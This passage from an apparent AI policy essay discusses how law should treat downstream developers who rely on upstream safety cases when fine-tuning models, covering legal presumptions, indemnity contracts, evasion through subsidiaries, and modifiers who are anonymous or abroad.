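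Upstream developers have the expertise to set these limits and can revise them quickly. But they also have commercial reasons to make them too loose or too tight, so the reviewer should check for both. A downstream developer should be able to challenge a limit that has no safety justification.

### What should reliance do legally?

The clause lets a developer rely on an upstream safety case but leaves open what happens if something still goes wrong. A legislature could make proper reliance a full defence, so that the developer is taken to have complied whatever happens. It could create a rebuttable presumption, under which the developer is taken to have complied unless someone proves otherwise. Or it could treat reliance as evidence of reasonable care, for a court to weigh with the other evidence.

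Suppose criminals use the security firm's model to break into a hospital. The firm may have done everything properly, but the upstream hacking test was too easy and the 20% limit was never safe. Or the upstream case may have been sound, but the firm misused it by running 20 tests and reporting only the best result.

| Legal effect | Faulty upstream case, careful firm | Sound upstream case, misused by the firm |
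|---|---|---|
| Full defence | The firm is safe, even if it had begun to suspect the test | The firm loses the defence if somebody discovers the other 19 tests |
| Rebuttable presumption | The firm is safe unless the regulator proves that it had reason to doubt the case | The firm cannot show that it met the conditions, or the regulator rebuts the presumption |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The firm will probably be safe, but cannot be sure until a court decides | The selective testing counts heavily against the firm |

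A full defence gives firms the most certainty, but it also rewards them for not asking questions. A legislature could deny the defence to firms that had reason to doubt the upstream case, as the clause does, but firms would lose much of that certainty if they had to prove they had no such reason. Treating reliance only as evidence gives firms too little certainty. The pesticide supplier's lawyer still could not say whether the supplier had complied, and might advise dropping the project.

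A rebuttable presumption is the best choice for regulatory penalties. The firm would have to prove what it changed, what it tested and that its results were within the limits, since it knows these facts best. The regulator would then have to prove that the firm had reason to doubt the upstream case. EU law attaches a similar presumption to official standards.

The presumption should not prevent the regulator from ordering a firm to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. If the hacking test was too easy, the security firm's model is dangerous no matter how careful the firm was. Letting the firm keep selling it would be reckless, even though punishing the firm would be unfair.

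Compensation is a different issue because the hospital has suffered a loss and had no part in either company's decisions. In a negligence claim, the firm's proper reliance should count as evidence of reasonable care, and the hospital should be able to sue the upstream developer for setting a limit carelessly. Williams and colleagues mention that policymakers could help victims by creating an evidentiary presumption of responsibility. Such a presumption might apply to an upstream developer whose limits turn out to be wrong, since the hospital would struggle to prove how the company chose them. Where liability does not depend on carelessness, as under the EU's product liability rules, reliance would mainly affect how the two companies divide the compensation between them.

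*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls the layer of an AI system that failed should be liable for the failure. Under this rule, a downstream company recorded as the owner of the finished system would not be responsible for layers it cannot control. The rule works well when the failure is in the consultancy's scaffolding or in a filter on the upstream company's servers, but less well for fine-tuned weights, because both companies shaped the same layer and nobody may be able to tell whose training caused the harm. This is another reason to require records of tests.

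### Contracts and indemnities

Companies may try to change this division by contract. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service could include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses, in favour of either company. They also mention licences that would make a downstream developer pay any fines the upstream developer incurs because of the downstream modifications.

Such a term can encourage customers to be careful but also let the upstream developer sell fine-tuning without worrying about the results. If the pesticide supplier has promised to cover all losses, the upstream developer has less reason to warn it about weakened refusals. The promise may also be worthless, since a small supplier could not pay for a major disaster. The law should therefore allow companies to share costs by contract but not to transfer the duty. It should also void any term that makes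 a customer pay for errors in the upstream safety case.

Small firms need this protection because they have little power to negotiate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes many companies depending on a few upstream providers with immense power. Standard contract terms could help a little. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act encourages the AI Office to develop voluntary model contract terms, and that a group working on public procurement has already drafted some with the European Commission's support. Similar terms for fine-tuning could require the supplier to disclose the limits of the safety case and give notice of changes. But a dominant supplier can ignore voluntary terms, so the most important ones should be mandatory.

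Contracts also reach only the next company in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the idea that companies can see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they contract with. Alibaba may know that Unsloth has repackaged its model but know nothing about the firms that later build on Unsloth's version. Under the clause, each developer would pass the record to the next, even if the first and last had never dealt with each other.

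### Splitting the work among companies

A company could try to avoid the law by splitting its work among subsidiaries. It might put its fine-tuning in a small subsidiary to use the short form, or have three subsidiaries each make a change that looks harmless alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar trick, in which a developer spreads its research spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They point out that other areas of law already have remedies. Courts can sometimes hold a parent company responsible for what its subsidiary does, US labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control.

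Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious among the few companies at the frontier. It would be less obvious among thousands of downstream developers, so the law should count companies under common control as one when deciding who is a small firm. It should also cover contractors that modify a model on somebody else's instructions. Williams and colleagues' idea of holding the party with economic authority responsible would do this. Developers couldn't avoid the duty by splitting a modification into smaller changes, because the clause applies to the total risk of the final version, whoever made the earlier changes.

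### Modifiers who cannot be identified or reached

Some developers publish modified models anonymously, and others work in countries where the regulator has no power. Models cross borders easily. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* cites an argument that companies are likely to exploit the AI Act's geographical limits to serve EU customers while avoiding its requirements. A legislature can apply the duty to anyone who supplies a modified model in its territory, wherever the modification took place. The regulator could enforce this duty against a foreign company with local customers or assets, but not against an anonymous account.

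The regulator can still enforce the rules against businesses that build on anonymously modified models. A start-up that downloads a modified model with no record cannot show how much of the buffer earlier developers have used. It would have to test the model itself, write its own safety argument or choose a model with a record. Developers who want businesses to use their models would then have a reason to keep records, even if no regulator could punish them.

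Customers who ask for records could also make up for weak enforcement. Suppose a firm can skip a test that costs $50,000, and the regulator inspects one firm in 50. Skipping the test would cost more on average than running it only if the fine exceeded $2.5 million. Many small firms could not pay that much, so a larger fine would not deter them any further. A firm whose customers refuse to buy without a test record loses money at once. Model hubs could help by displaying the records, though Williams and colleagues leave open whether hubs and hosting companies should have duties.

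None of this would stop someone who modifies a model to misuse it and never sells it. Criminal law may deter some of these people, but an upstream developer deciding whether to publish its weights has to assume that the law will not deter all of them.
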